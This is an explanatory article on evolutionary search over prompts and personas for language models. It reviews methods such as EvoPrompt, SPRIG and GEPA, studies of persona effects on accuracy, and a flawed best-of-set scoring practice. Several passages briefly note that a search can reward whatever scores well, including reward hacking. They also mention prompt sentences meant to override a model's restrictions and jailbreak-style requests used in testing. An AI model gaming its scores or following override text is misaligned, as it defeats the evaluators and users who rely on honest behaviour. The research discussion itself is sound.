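# Evolutionary search over prompts and personas for language models

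## Personas, prompts and evolutionary search: the basics

Evolutionary prompt search is a family of methods for changing a language model's behavior by rewriting its prompt, without changing the model itself. A program keeps several versions of the prompt, measures how the model performs with each, and writes new versions from the better ones. The idea comes from genetic algorithms, a technique from the 1970s, and researchers began applying it to large language models around 2023. It has since reached commercial products. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent whose instructions evolve on a roughly weekly cycle.

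The method works because a model's output depends heavily on its input. A trained language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed while people use it. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far (the context) and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the process. If two people get different answers from the same model with the same settings, either their contexts differed or chance affected the choice of tokens. Whoever writes the beginning of the context therefore has considerable influence over what follows.

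In most products that beginning is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages and applies to the whole conversation. Anthropic's Claude apps start every conversation with one, according to the company's *System prompts* documentation. The prompt supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, and Anthropic revises it periodically. For *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) gathered 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. Those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words.

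### What goes into a prompt

A persona is the part of a prompt that tells the model what character, role or disposition to adopt, such as "You are a cautious auditor." A task instruction states the job, such as answering a customer's complaint. A worked example shows a complaint and a good reply for the model to imitate. A rule requires or forbids something whatever the persona, such as "never promise a refund above £50". *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, lists similar parts, including directives, examples, roles (or personas) and style instructions.

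The refund rule tells the assistant what to do in one kind of case. The auditor persona influences every reply without fully determining any of them, because the model draws on what it learned in training about how auditors talk and act. This makes a persona easy to write, but its effects are hard to predict. An assistant with the auditor persona might check the order record before replying, as the shop would want, or it might treat every customer as a suspect.

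Personas are common in prompts but make up a small part of them. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected about 57,500 prompts from public software code and found that assigning the model a role was by far the most frequent technique, at over 45% of the instances they counted. Yet role specifications made up only 8.1% of the separate instructions in those prompts, compared with 11% for constraints. The share is smaller still in vendors' much longer system prompts, where Patsakis and colleagues assigned 2.9% of the words to identity or persona and 58% to tools and protocols. Those figures are rough, because their automatic classifier got only 35 of 48 test passages right.

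A short passage can still have a large effect inside the model. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran the same queries through 17 models with and without various system prompts and compared the internal activity layer by layer. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts measurably altered about 50% of the layers on average and safety prompts about 7%, although the two kinds were nearly the same length. This suggests that the persona is worth varying, but altered layers don't guarantee better answers, and the result doesn't show which personas to use.

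### Why choosing a prompt is a search problem

Nobody can reliably predict a prompt's effect from its wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects examples from older models. Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Cao and colleagues measured a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which Meta released in 2023. The worst prompt scored 9.38%.

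Newer models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt, at least on questions with a right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test, with no prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. The frontier models scored between 97% and 99% under every condition. The smaller models showed no significant differences either, but their scores varied too much to establish that the prompts were equivalent. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for newer models and saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Rules about code comments that had helped older models avoid mistakes were hindering newer ones with better judgement.

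Wording still matters when a model scores 98%. The model has almost no room to improve its accuracy, but a prompt can change other things. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports prompts that changed which evidence a model selected for a claim without improving its final verdict, a change the score alone would not reveal. For a customer-service assistant, where much of the quality lies in tone and in how far to trust the customer, such shifts may be most of what a persona contributes. They are hard to predict from the prompt's text because models do not follow system prompts consistently, especially over long conversations. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) therefore concludes that anyone governing these prompts has to test what they do.

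A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to test them all.

Training a model's weights means searching an even larger space, but weights are numbers, so calculus can provide a gradient, the direction in which to nudge each number to raise the score slightly. Text is discrete, so it can't be adjusted this way. There is no sentence one hundredth of the way from "warm" to "cautious". Many of the strongest models are also available only through an interface that accepts and returns text, without access to weights or gradients. For this reason, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) used evolutionary algorithms in *EvoPrompt*, which need only the score. People who have a model's weights can use gradients to pick individual tokens, but Biddulph and Carroll (2026) point out in *Prompt Optimization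 Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that this produces effective prompts that no human can read.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper on one widely used prompt optimiser, give the problem a compact form. Write π for the prompt, θ for the weights, x for a task and m for whatever the evaluator needs to grade it, such as the correct answer. The system produces an output Φ(x; π, θ), and a metric μ turns that output into a score between 0 and 1. With the weights held fixed, the aim is to find

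π* = argmax over π of E[ μ( Φ(x; π, θ), m ) ],

the prompt with the highest average score over the tasks the system will meet. In practice there is also a budget, because every evaluation costs time and money.

### Two generations of a customer-service persona

Suppose a shop wants a persona for the assistant that answers customer complaints. It has ten old complaints to try personas on. The model, task instruction and refund rules stay the same, and only the persona varies. The numbers in this example are invented.

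The shop begins with four personas. Each is a candidate, something the search can score and change, and the four together are the population, the set of candidates the search holds at one time. To score a candidate, the shop runs the model on a complaint under that persona. One complete run is called a rollout. A second language model, the LLM judge, then marks the reply pass or fail using a short checklist that covers whether it addresses the complaint, agrees with the order record and offers a remedy the shop allows. The candidate's fitness, the number the search uses to rank it, is its count of passes out of ten.

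| Generation | Candidate | Persona | Origin | Fitness (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | You are a cautious auditor. | Written by hand | 5 |
| Start | B | You are a warm hotel host. | Written by hand | 6 |
| Start | C | You are a brisk technician. | Written by hand | 4 |
| Start | D | You are a helpful assistant. | Written by hand | 3 |
| 1 | E | You are a warm hotel host who checks the order record before promising anything. | Crossover of A and B | 8 |
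| 1 | F | You are a warm hotel host who apologises once and then names the remedy. | Mutation of B | 7 |
| 2 | G | You are a warm hotel host who checks the order record, apologises once and then names the remedy. | Crossover of E and F | 9 |
| 2 | H | You are a warm hotel host who checks the order record twice before answering anything. | Mutation of E | 4 |

Selection means choosing which candidates survive and which become parents. Here the two fittest, A and B, become parents. Crossover combines two parents to make a new candidate, in this case E, which has the host's manner and the auditor's habit of checking. Mutation makes a new candidate by altering a copy of one parent, as when B is changed to produce F. E and F replace the two weakest candidates, C and D, so the population stays at four. One round of selecting, varying and scoring is called a generation.

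In the next generation E and F are the fittest, so they become the parents. Their crossover, G, passes on nine complaints. H, a mutation of E, does badly because the assistant now stalls when it should reply, so the search drops H along with A. The average fitness of the population has risen from 4.5 to 6.5 to 7.5. The search has used 80 rollouts, 40 for the starting four candidates and 20 for each generation after that. Survivors keep their old scores, so only new candidates need rollouts.

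In early genetic algorithms, mutation and crossover were blind edits to strings of symbols. Such edits usually ruin a sentence, so Guo and colleagues had a language model perform both operations, following written instructions, to keep the offspring readable. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) applies the same scheme directly to personas. In each generation, the search samples a parent persona, collects runs on a small batch of tasks, analyzes them and proposes a child persona, which must pass several checks before it can join the population.

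LinkedIn engineers evolved prompts for deciding whether a support request needed a search of the help pages or a human consultant. Over two generations, the population's average accuracy rose from 62.6% to 68.0%, and the best prompt's rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. The average reached only 64.0% without mutation and 63.3% without crossover. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that both operations matter. They may well be right, but the dataset held 30 cases, so the best prompt's gain comes to two more correct answers. The evidence in the invented table is weaker still, because the shop's G beat E by a single complaint.

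The judge also makes mistakes. On 100 LinkedIn support chats, automatic grading agreed with human labels 87% of the time when it scored several aspects of a reply separately, and 67% of the time when it gave a single overall score. The method's central difficulty is that the search finds whatever scores well, which may not be what anyone wanted.

### Changing the text and changing the weights

The main alternative to rewriting the prompt is to retrain the model, often by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Biddulph and Carroll describe weights and prompts as different places to store knowledge, of which only the prompt is in ordinary language that people can read and edit. Prompts are also quicker to change, and LinkedIn avoided retraining because its support policies change too fast for it. Prompt search can also need much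 less sampling. Agrawal and colleagues report that their optimiser beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average over six tasks, while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts. But a prompt can hold only a limited amount of information, and it can only draw out what the fixed weights are able to do. In two of the three settings that Biddulph and Carroll studied, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning. The two approaches can also be combined. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) evolves system prompts during the same training run that updates the weights.

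### What the search is looking for

The shop wanted one persona for one task and could judge each candidate separately. Other searches have different aims, which determine what counts as a candidate and what the fitness score measures.

A company testing its assistant on many kinds of customer needs a varied set of personas. Ten angry customers, however good individually, would be of little use if they were all angry in the same way, so fitness has to take account of the differences between personas. *Persona Generators* (2026) evolves a program that writes a whole set of personas. Most of the computation went on generating the personas and simulating their behaviour, which took 25 million calls to a smaller model, while mutating the programs took about 1,000 model calls.

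A search can also evolve rules for a group of agents. If the shop had separate agents for billing, delivery and refunds, it might search for a shared rule such as "the agent that opens a complaint keeps it until the customer has an answer". The candidate is the rule set, and its fitness depends on how well the agents perform together. The search could still select a rule that slows the billing agent if fewer complaints get lost between the three agents.

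## Whether a task has a best persona

Anyone who searches for a persona assumes that there is one worth finding. The shop in the example above kept its warm hotel host and dropped its brisk technician because the host had six passes and the technician had four. That choice makes sense only if three things are true. Personas have to change how well the model does the job. Some persona has to be reliably better for the job, not just on the ten complaints used to score it. And the shop has to be able to pick that persona before the next complaint arrives, because it can't answer a customer five times and send the best reply.

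Researchers have tested all three, mostly on exam questions, where right answers are easy to count. They have good evidence that personas change performance, but patchy evidence that any particular persona is reliably better. They have very little evidence that anyone can choose the right persona for each question, although some published results seem to show that they can.

### Personas change accuracy, often for the worse

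The best-known negative result comes from Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tested 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend. Open models from four families answered 2,410 questions in each role, taken from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one. Most made no detectable difference, and a few made the answers worse. The lawyer role did beat the doctor role on law questions, but matching the role to the subject helped by only about 0.4 percentage points on average.

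Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much more positive results in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined an expert role with a request to think step by step, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, and report gains of up to 44 points. Google's Gemma3-12b gained that much on a set of algebra problems with five answer options, scoring 23% when asked only to think step by step and 67% with the role added. But 23% is roughly what guessing would score, and the same model got 85% of grade-school maths problems right without any role, so it probably wasn't guessing at algebra. It seems more likely that the scoring software, which looked for the first suitable letter in each reply, often picked the wrong one, and that the role changed how the model laid out its answer.

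The role helped much less where the starting score was already high. GPT-4o got 88.6% of the grade-school problems right with a plain prompt and 88.5% with the role and the step-by-step request. Some scores fell sharply. Microsoft's Phi4-14b dropped from 73.2% to 40.0% on a set of commonsense questions, though answer formats may have contributed there too.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) first defined how personas should affect performance. An expert persona should at least not lower it, and an irrelevant detail should not change it. They then tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, and in many of these cases they made no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B, which did particularly well, improved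 on 37% of tasks when told it was an expert in a fairly specific field such as ancient history.

When the researchers gave the models irrelevant details, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", performance changed significantly on 14% to 59% of tasks, with drops of almost 30 points. These figures are for the worst of twelve names or six colours. The lowest of twelve noisy scores will usually look bad, so chance probably explains some of the smaller drops, but it can't explain a drop of almost 30 points on a task with hundreds of questions. In a persona search, a mutation can therefore raise or lower fitness by changing a word that has nothing to do with the task.

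Expert personas can also impair recall. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with their shortest expert description and to 66.3% with their longest. They suggest that the persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from retrieving facts. This is a conjecture, but it fits the larger drop with the longest description.

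### Whether the same persona keeps winning

Rewording a question can change which persona performs best. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested 41 personas on five open models with about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. It used 48 settings, which combined four persona wordings, four question wordings and three temperatures (the temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token). All the variants resembled ones used in earlier research, yet the best and worst personas differed from one setting to another. The wording of the question caused more instability than the temperature did.

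Average accuracy hides much of this. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, accuracy under a given persona differed by only 1.6 points between two typical settings. But of the questions a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only about 47% correctly in all 48. That is a demanding standard, since one unlucky run is enough to fail it, but it shows that a single run is weak evidence of whether a persona can answer a question. Larger models were generally more consistent. If that trend continues, personas will be easier to rank on frontier models, but the differences between them may also be smaller, since those models scored about the same with an expert persona as without one in the law-school test.

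Some patterns appear at the level of whole tasks. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expertise helped or did no harm on history questions in every model, and hurt or made no difference on physics and engineering. Accuracy also rose with the persona's level of education, how closely its field matched the task, and how specialised it was, by an average of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8 points per step respectively. These effects are real, but too small for the shop to detect in ten complaints.

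Other effects are large and repeatable but have little to do with which persona the model gets. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, changed models' personalities by adjusting neuron activity instead of the prompt. For each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and extraversion, they identified neurons that were more active in high-trait or in low-trait examples, then amplified some and suppressed others while the model ran. This gave them ten personas, a high and a low version of each trait, which they tested on six benchmarks.

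Across four models of similar size, all ten personas raised average scores on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions that software can check, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten lowered scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, by as much as 39.5 points for low extraversion. Chen and colleagues rightly call these shifts reproducible. But if turning extraversion up and turning it down both improve instruction-following, most of the improvement can't come from extraversion. It probably comes from adjusting the network's neurons at all, whichever trait is targeted. A trait's own effect is the difference between its high and low versions, and high openness did score 11.2 points above low openness on average. However, a prompt search can't adjust neurons, and no one has shown that a written description of an open-minded assistant would have the same effect.

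Hu and colleagues saw something similar with written personas. They tested models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and every persona improved the models' scores on reasoning, coding and science questions. Personas with expertise matching the question did no better than random ones. Their explanation is that any long, structured passage at the start triggers the reasoning habits these models learned in training. A search run on such a model would still produce a winner, but the candidates would be nearly equal.

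### The best persona for each question

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose substantially when they took whichever of the 162 roles worked best on each question. This makes it seem that each question has its own right persona and someone only needs to find it.

Zheng and colleagues noted that this was an upper bound, because it used the test answers to choose the role. They then tried choosing roles without the answers. One method picked the role whose wording was most similar to the question. Another used a small classifier to identify the question's subject, with 78.1% accuracy, and then picked the role that had done best on that subject in the training questions. A third trained a classifier to predict successful roles directly. Most of these methods barely beat picking a role at random. None of the 162 roles had significantly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, and with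 that model the methods did worse than random. They concluded that the effect of a persona may be unpredictable.

A large gain from hindsight needs no hidden match between personas and questions. Suppose that five personas are interchangeable. Each has a 0.6 probability of answering any question correctly, independently of the others. All five fail with probability 0.4⁵, which is about 0.01, so at least one of them is right on 99% of questions. A researcher who credits the best persona for each question will report 99% accuracy. A user who picks one persona, or switches between the five by any rule whatever, will get 60%. In general, k interchangeable personas with accuracy p will appear to score

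1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which rises with every persona added to the set, even though none of them is any better than the rest.

Real personas aren't independent, because an easy question is easy for all of them. That shrinks the illusion without removing it. Suppose all five personas get half the questions right, all five get 30% wrong, and on the remaining 20% each has an even chance. Each persona still scores 60%, but at least one is right on 69% of the questions. (The winner of an ordinary search has an inflated score too, but there the search picks one persona for all the questions, so the inflation is usually smaller.)

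The same thing happens without personas. *OracleProto* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting by language models, reports results from three runs of the same configuration on each question. Counting a question as correct if any run got it right added between 12.4 and 20.2 points to the score of a single run. GPT-5.4 was right at least once on 79.7% of the questions and right all three times on 49.7%. If the three runs had been labeled "auditor", "host" and "technician", the gap would have looked like evidence for choosing a different persona for each question.

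### The routing study's "hits"

Chen and colleagues proposed Dynamic Persona Routing, which chooses personas in advance using only earlier results. They set aside 90% of each benchmark as a reference set and recorded which of the ten personas solved each question in it. For a new question, the method finds the most similar reference question, based on the words they share, and recommends every persona that solved it.

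The scoring is flawed. They counted a "hit" whenever the recommended set contained at least one persona that could solve the new question, and compared the hit rate with the accuracy of the best single fixed condition. This is the best-of-set fallacy, because the set gets up to ten attempts at each question and the fixed condition gets one. The method as described never chooses one persona from the set, so its hit rate isn't an accuracy that any user could obtain.

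The last column below, added here for comparison, gives the calculated chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds if each has the accuracy of the fixed condition.

| Benchmark | Questions tested | Hit rate (%) | Best fixed condition (%) | Two independent attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44 | 52.3 | 42.0 | 66.3 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 75 | 78.7 | 54.1 | 78.9 |
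| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 1,203 | 43.1 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 54 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 85.9 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 651 | 62.1 | 63.4 | 86.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 131 | 67.2 | 72.2 | 92.3 |

Two lucky draws would produce the entire headline gain of nearly 25 points on MuSR. The hit rates can't show whether the router works, because nobody knows how many personas each set held or how strongly their successes were correlated. A fair test would pick one persona from the set before running the model, or compare the recommended set with random sets of the same size.

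Even with this generous scoring, the hit rate on BBH and GSM8K was below the fixed score. This can happen because the set is empty when no persona solved the reference question, and an empty set counts as a miss. The fixed scores for BBH, MuSR and GSM8K also match, to the decimal, the same model's scores with no persona, so the best available setting on those three seems to have been no persona. Some of the samples are also very small, and the ten-point gain on GPQA amounts to four or five questions.

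### What a fair test of selection looks like

One remedy is to estimate how big the hindsight gap would be if the members of the set were interchangeable, and then see whether the observed gap is bigger. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) applies this check to trained models on maths problems with pictures. The gap exceeded the chance level at the usual 5% threshold in only one of 13 comparisons, about what chance alone would produce. The same check would work unchanged for personas, and the results of Zheng and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues both need it.

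Noise also limits what a router can learn from past results. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. On the study's scale of response quality, repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.56. A model's particular advantage on a prompt, which is what a router tries to exploit, had a standard deviation of 0.54. The reliability of a single answer as a measure of that advantage is therefore

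0.54² / (0.54² + 0.56²) ≈ 0.48,

where 1 would mean no noise. Averaging five answers would raise it to about 0.82. If personas behave like models in this respect, a table with one result for each persona on each question is about half noise. Five runs of all 162 roles on all 2,410 of Zheng's questions would take nearly two million runs for one model, and it would still cover only those questions.

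A router can also choose after the model has answered. *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* (2024) proposes running the model once with a persona and once without, then selecting one of the two answers. A user can do this as long as the selection step doesn't use the correct answer. The method takes at least two runs, so the natural comparison is with two runs of the plain model and the same selection step.

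Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested persona prompting on 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Their system chose one of 38 expert roles for each question before GPT-4o mini answered it, and a different model graded the answer without knowing which condition had produced it. Their best selector shortlisted roles by similarity and had a language model pick from the shortlist. It averaged 4.38 out of 5, against 4.39 with no role, and the difference was not significant. A selector that used similarity alone averaged 4.35, so choosing roles more carefully helped, but not enough to beat using no role.

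Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a little more success by having one model read each question and write a suitable expert description before another model answered. The more specific descriptions produced statistically significant gains overall. The method only names the question's subject, so it doesn't depend on finding out which character suits which question. However, asking a model to name its own best role for a whole benchmark can lower its score. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored 68.5% on the algebra problems with the role it had suggested, 80.3% with a plain prompt, and 82.7% with a role the researchers had picked by trying all eight on a smaller model.

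### Tasks where a search has something stable to find

Results for personas are better when the task has no single right answer and quality depends partly on how the model does it. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role and then a task, such as writing a clinical guideline as a cardiologist. The researchers wrote two versions of each request, identical except for the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Eight models then continued each conversation for up to five turns with a simulated user. An LLM judge applied the same checklist to both versions, and software checked the constraints.

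Expert depth, meaning attention to priorities, trade-offs and edge cases, rose by 18 to 20 points in the four Qwen3.5 models, 10.5 in Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 in GPT-5.4. It hardly changed in Llama-3.3-70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Procedural completeness, meaning whether a plan or piece of code is finished and usable, rose by 4 to 16 points in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it fell by nearly 5. Longer answers explain part of these gains. When the researchers compared only Qwen answers of similar length, the gain in depth fell by about half. Judges from three other model families also preferred the persona versions on both qualities, though the gain in depth was almost zero with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

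The drop in constraint-following was larger and more uniform. The share of replies that obeyed every constraint fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models, and length doesn't explain the fall. In one case, the user wanted a search pattern for German salary data and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. With the role of "analyst", it added an explanation containing four commas. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, improved instruction-following by altering neurons. Ji and colleagues' result is the better guide for anyone searching over prompts, because they changed only the text.

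It is less certain that the persona makes answers less factual. Ji and colleagues counted statistics, citations and other specifics that the model gave without support, but didn't check whether they were false. The change ranged from 2.5 points worse to 0.9 points better. In the Qwen models, the change disappeared after adjusting for length, so the persona seems to worsen the score by making the model write more.

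Xiao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in single answers. Their selected roles raised expert depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, so the overall averages were about the same. Answers with a role scored slightly higher on questions asking for advice (4.40 to 4.38), while answers without one scored higher on questions asking for an explanation (4.44 to 4.32). A persona can also improve safety. When Hu and colleagues gave a model a "Safety Monitor" persona, its refusal rate on requests designed to make it break its rules rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A shorter version of the persona produced about half that gain.

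A search is therefore most likely to succeed on tasks that call for advice, procedure, tone or caution, where effects are large enough to measure and recur across several models. It is least likely to succeed on factual multiple-choice questions, where the typical effect is under a point and a change of format can reorder the candidates. The shop's complaints belong to the first group, but the evidence for that group mostly compares a suitable role with no role. Ji and colleagues never tested a cardiologist against an emergency nurse, so their gains show that a role is worth trying but provide little evidence about small differences between good roles.

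The best persona also depends on how answers are scored. If the shop's checklist rewards thoroughness, the search will tend to favour experts who write at length. If it rewards plain answers, a prompt with no persona may win, so the candidates should include a blank persona. A search can allow this if its rules for building prompts make the persona optional. The shop's winner in this invented example, G, owed much of its success to the words "checks the order record", which are closer to an instruction than to a character.

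## How the search works: candidates, variation and selection

A search can only find prompts that its candidate format can express. Anyone setting up a search therefore has to choose that format before deciding how to vary candidates and select among them.

### What a candidate can be

The simplest candidate is free text, as in the shop's example. The search can reach any wording, so a rewrite can add a fact, a rule or a procedure that nobody supplied at the start. It can also ruin the prompt, especially when a small model does the editing. In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025) had models with 3 to 9 billion weights rewrite their own prompts using existing free-text methods. In a task that involved labelling posts as hateful or not hateful, one rewritten prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" instead, and accuracy fell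 from 83% to zero. Another rewrite added a question about cheese sales from the training data, and the model then tried to answer that question whatever it was asked.

In a stricter design, the wording is fixed in advance and the search chooses only which sentences to include. Zaroual, Carucci and colleagues used this design in *Evolutionary System-Prompt Optimization for LLM Agents in Competitive Market Simulations* for simulated firms that set prices and product quality. They built each firm's prompt from short components, such as instructions, constraints and market facts. A string of ones and zeros, called the genome, records which components are included. With eight components, 10110000 means the prompt contains the first, third and fourth. Mutation can flip a digit, and crossover can take some digits from each parent, so the search needs no language model to write the offspring.

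Eight components allow 2⁸ = 256 prompts, and 14 allow 16,384. Every prompt is readable, and comparing two genomes shows exactly which sentences differ. But the search can't add new sentences or reword existing ones.

The 14-component version included some neutral and some harmful instructions, and profit was the only measure of fitness. The search quickly eliminated the harmful instructions, while the neutral ones drifted in and out of the population before disappearing. This is to be expected, because a harmful instruction lowers profit in every generation, whereas a neutral one spreads or dies out by chance. An instruction still in the prompt halfway through a run may therefore have no effect on profit. Raising the temperature made the search less stable, since each firm's profit then depended more on chance.

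A grammar allows more variety than a list of switches while keeping the structure of the prompt intact. Hazman and colleagues divided prompts into six sections: persona, task, output format, worked examples, background context and a request to reason step by step. The persona, output format, context and reasoning sections were optional. For the persona, their rules amount to this:

- persona section → nothing, or an edited persona
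- edited persona → the original persona, or an edit applied to an edited persona

Because the second rule refers to itself, edits can accumulate. An edit can swap, remove or duplicate words, phrases or sentences, replace words with synonyms, or have a model paraphrase or summarise a passage. These edits could change "You are a cautious auditor" to "You are a careful auditor" or remove it. None of them is meant to introduce new information, so they couldn't turn the auditor into a warm hotel host.

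This search improved on the hand-written prompt in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The smallest model's accuracy on biomedical questions rose from 43.8% to 70.0%, but the largest model's accuracy on financial calculations fell from 61.9% to 49.8%. The 12 winning prompts used about 35 edits on average, yet none dropped an optional section.

Hazman and colleagues take this as a sign that the search keeps good text. But it doesn't show that the personas helped, because the starting prompt already had its sections and keeping them was the default. There would have been little selection pressure to remove a persona that made no difference.

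### Which components survive

Personas did much worse when the search could also choose other kinds of sentence. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 system-prompt sentences from earlier research and used GPT-4o to expand them to 9,000, with 1,000 in each of nine categories. Two of the categories were roles ("You are a mathematician") and good properties ("You are an empathetic assistant"). The others were styles, emotional appeals, scenarios (such as the offer of a $200 tip), attempts to override the model's restrictions, safety rules, instructions on how to go about answering, and requests for step-by-step reasoning.

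A candidate in SPRIG is an ordered list of these sentences. The search can add, delete, reorder, rephrase or merge them, so it can reach more prompts than a search that only turns sentences on or off. Most new candidates come from crossover, which randomly selects sentences from two parents.

Zhang and colleagues searched for a single system prompt that would work across 42 benchmarks. Running thousands of candidates on all of them would have taken far too long, so they trained a small model to predict a prompt's rank from its text. For new prompts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the true rankings, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. In each of 25 rounds, the researchers discarded the half of the population that the model ranked lower, then generated offspring from the best tenth until the population was back to 9,000. They also ran 100 randomly chosen prompts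 on the benchmarks and used the results to retrain the model.

Across three models with 7 to 12 billion weights, the average score was 0.52 without a system prompt and 0.63 with the evolved one. With "Let's think step by step" alone, the average was 0.60, about 70% of the way from 0.52 to 0.63.

The evolved prompts mostly repeat that advice. Instructions on how to answer and requests for step-by-step reasoning spread quickly, until a typical prompt had two or three of them. Roles appeared far less often than they would have by chance, and none of the three winning prompts contains one. The winner for Llama 3.1 8B begins "Decompose the question into smaller, logical steps to find the solution", and its only other sentence means almost the same thing.

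Sentences about good properties did better than roles. They also tell the model what disposition to adopt, so they are personas in the broad sense. They slowly became more common, reaching about one per prompt, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they support other components but don't help much on their own. No winning prompt included one either.

Most of SPRIG's benchmarks have right answers, so these results are a poor guide to tasks that depend on advice or tone, such as answering complaints sent to the shop. The evolved system prompts also didn't significantly improve the performance of larger models from the same three families, perhaps because those models break problems into steps without being told to.

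### Offspring written by a language model

EvoPrompt (Guo et al., 2023) starts with a population of N prompts, some written by people and some by a model. To make each new prompt, it picks two parent prompts and has GPT-3.5 combine them and then alter the result. After making N new prompts, it scores them on a set of examples and keeps the best N from the old and new prompts together.

EvoPrompt draws parents by roulette-wheel selection, which gives each prompt a chance proportional to its score. If sᵢ is the score of prompt i, its probability of being picked is

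pᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

Under roulette selection, three prompts that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 have chances of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 on each draw, which are their shares of the total score of 2.0. The weakest is still drawn a quarter of the time on average, so its wording remains available in case it combines well with a better prompt. The shop instead always bred from its two fittest personas. With roulette selection, even "You are a helpful assistant", which had 3 of the starting population's 18 passes, would have had a one-in-six chance on each draw.

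Roulette selection hardly favours the better prompts once the scores are close. Prompts scoring 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 have a 33.0%, 33.3% and 33.7% chance of being selected. Almost all the selection pressure then comes from keeping only the best N prompts.

Guo and colleagues also tried differential evolution, which makes more targeted changes. A model compares two prompts from the population and alters only the parts that differ, because wording shared by two prompts that survived selection is probably helping. It inserts the altered parts into the best prompt so far, then crosses the result with another existing prompt. The new prompt replaces that other prompt if it scores higher.

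On seven text-classification tasks with Alpaca-7b, a small model from 2023, human-written prompts averaged 71.1%, roulette selection 76.3% and differential evolution 77.1%. The gains were largest where the human prompt was poor. On judging whether a sentence is subjective, the human prompt scored 49.8%, about chance, and differential evolution scored 75.6%. On film-review sentiment, where the human prompt already scored 93.7%, differential evolution added about one point.

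The instruction that tells GPT-3.5 how to mutate a prompt is itself a prompt written by a person. Promptbreeder (Fernando et al., 2023) evolves these instructions too. It attaches a mutation prompt to each task prompt and evolves the two as a unit. Suppose one of the shop's personas carries the instruction "make the persona more specific" and another carries "make the persona more cheerful". If more specific personas produce better replies and more cheerful ones don't, the first instruction and its offspring will survive.

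Tao, Wu and Wong (2026) point out in *SePO* that although Promptbreeder evolves its mutation prompts, the instruction that tells the model how to change them is hand-written and never evolves. Promptbreeder also starts again for every new task, so it loses whatever it has learned about good mutations.

### GEPA's loop

The model that writes EvoPrompt's offspring gets the wording of the parents but no account of what went wrong when they ran. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) supplies that account. Agrawal and colleagues split the available tasks into a feedback set, which provides examples to learn from, and a validation set, which the search uses to compare candidates. The search begins with one simple prompt and repeats these steps:

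1. Pick a parent from the pool of accepted candidates.
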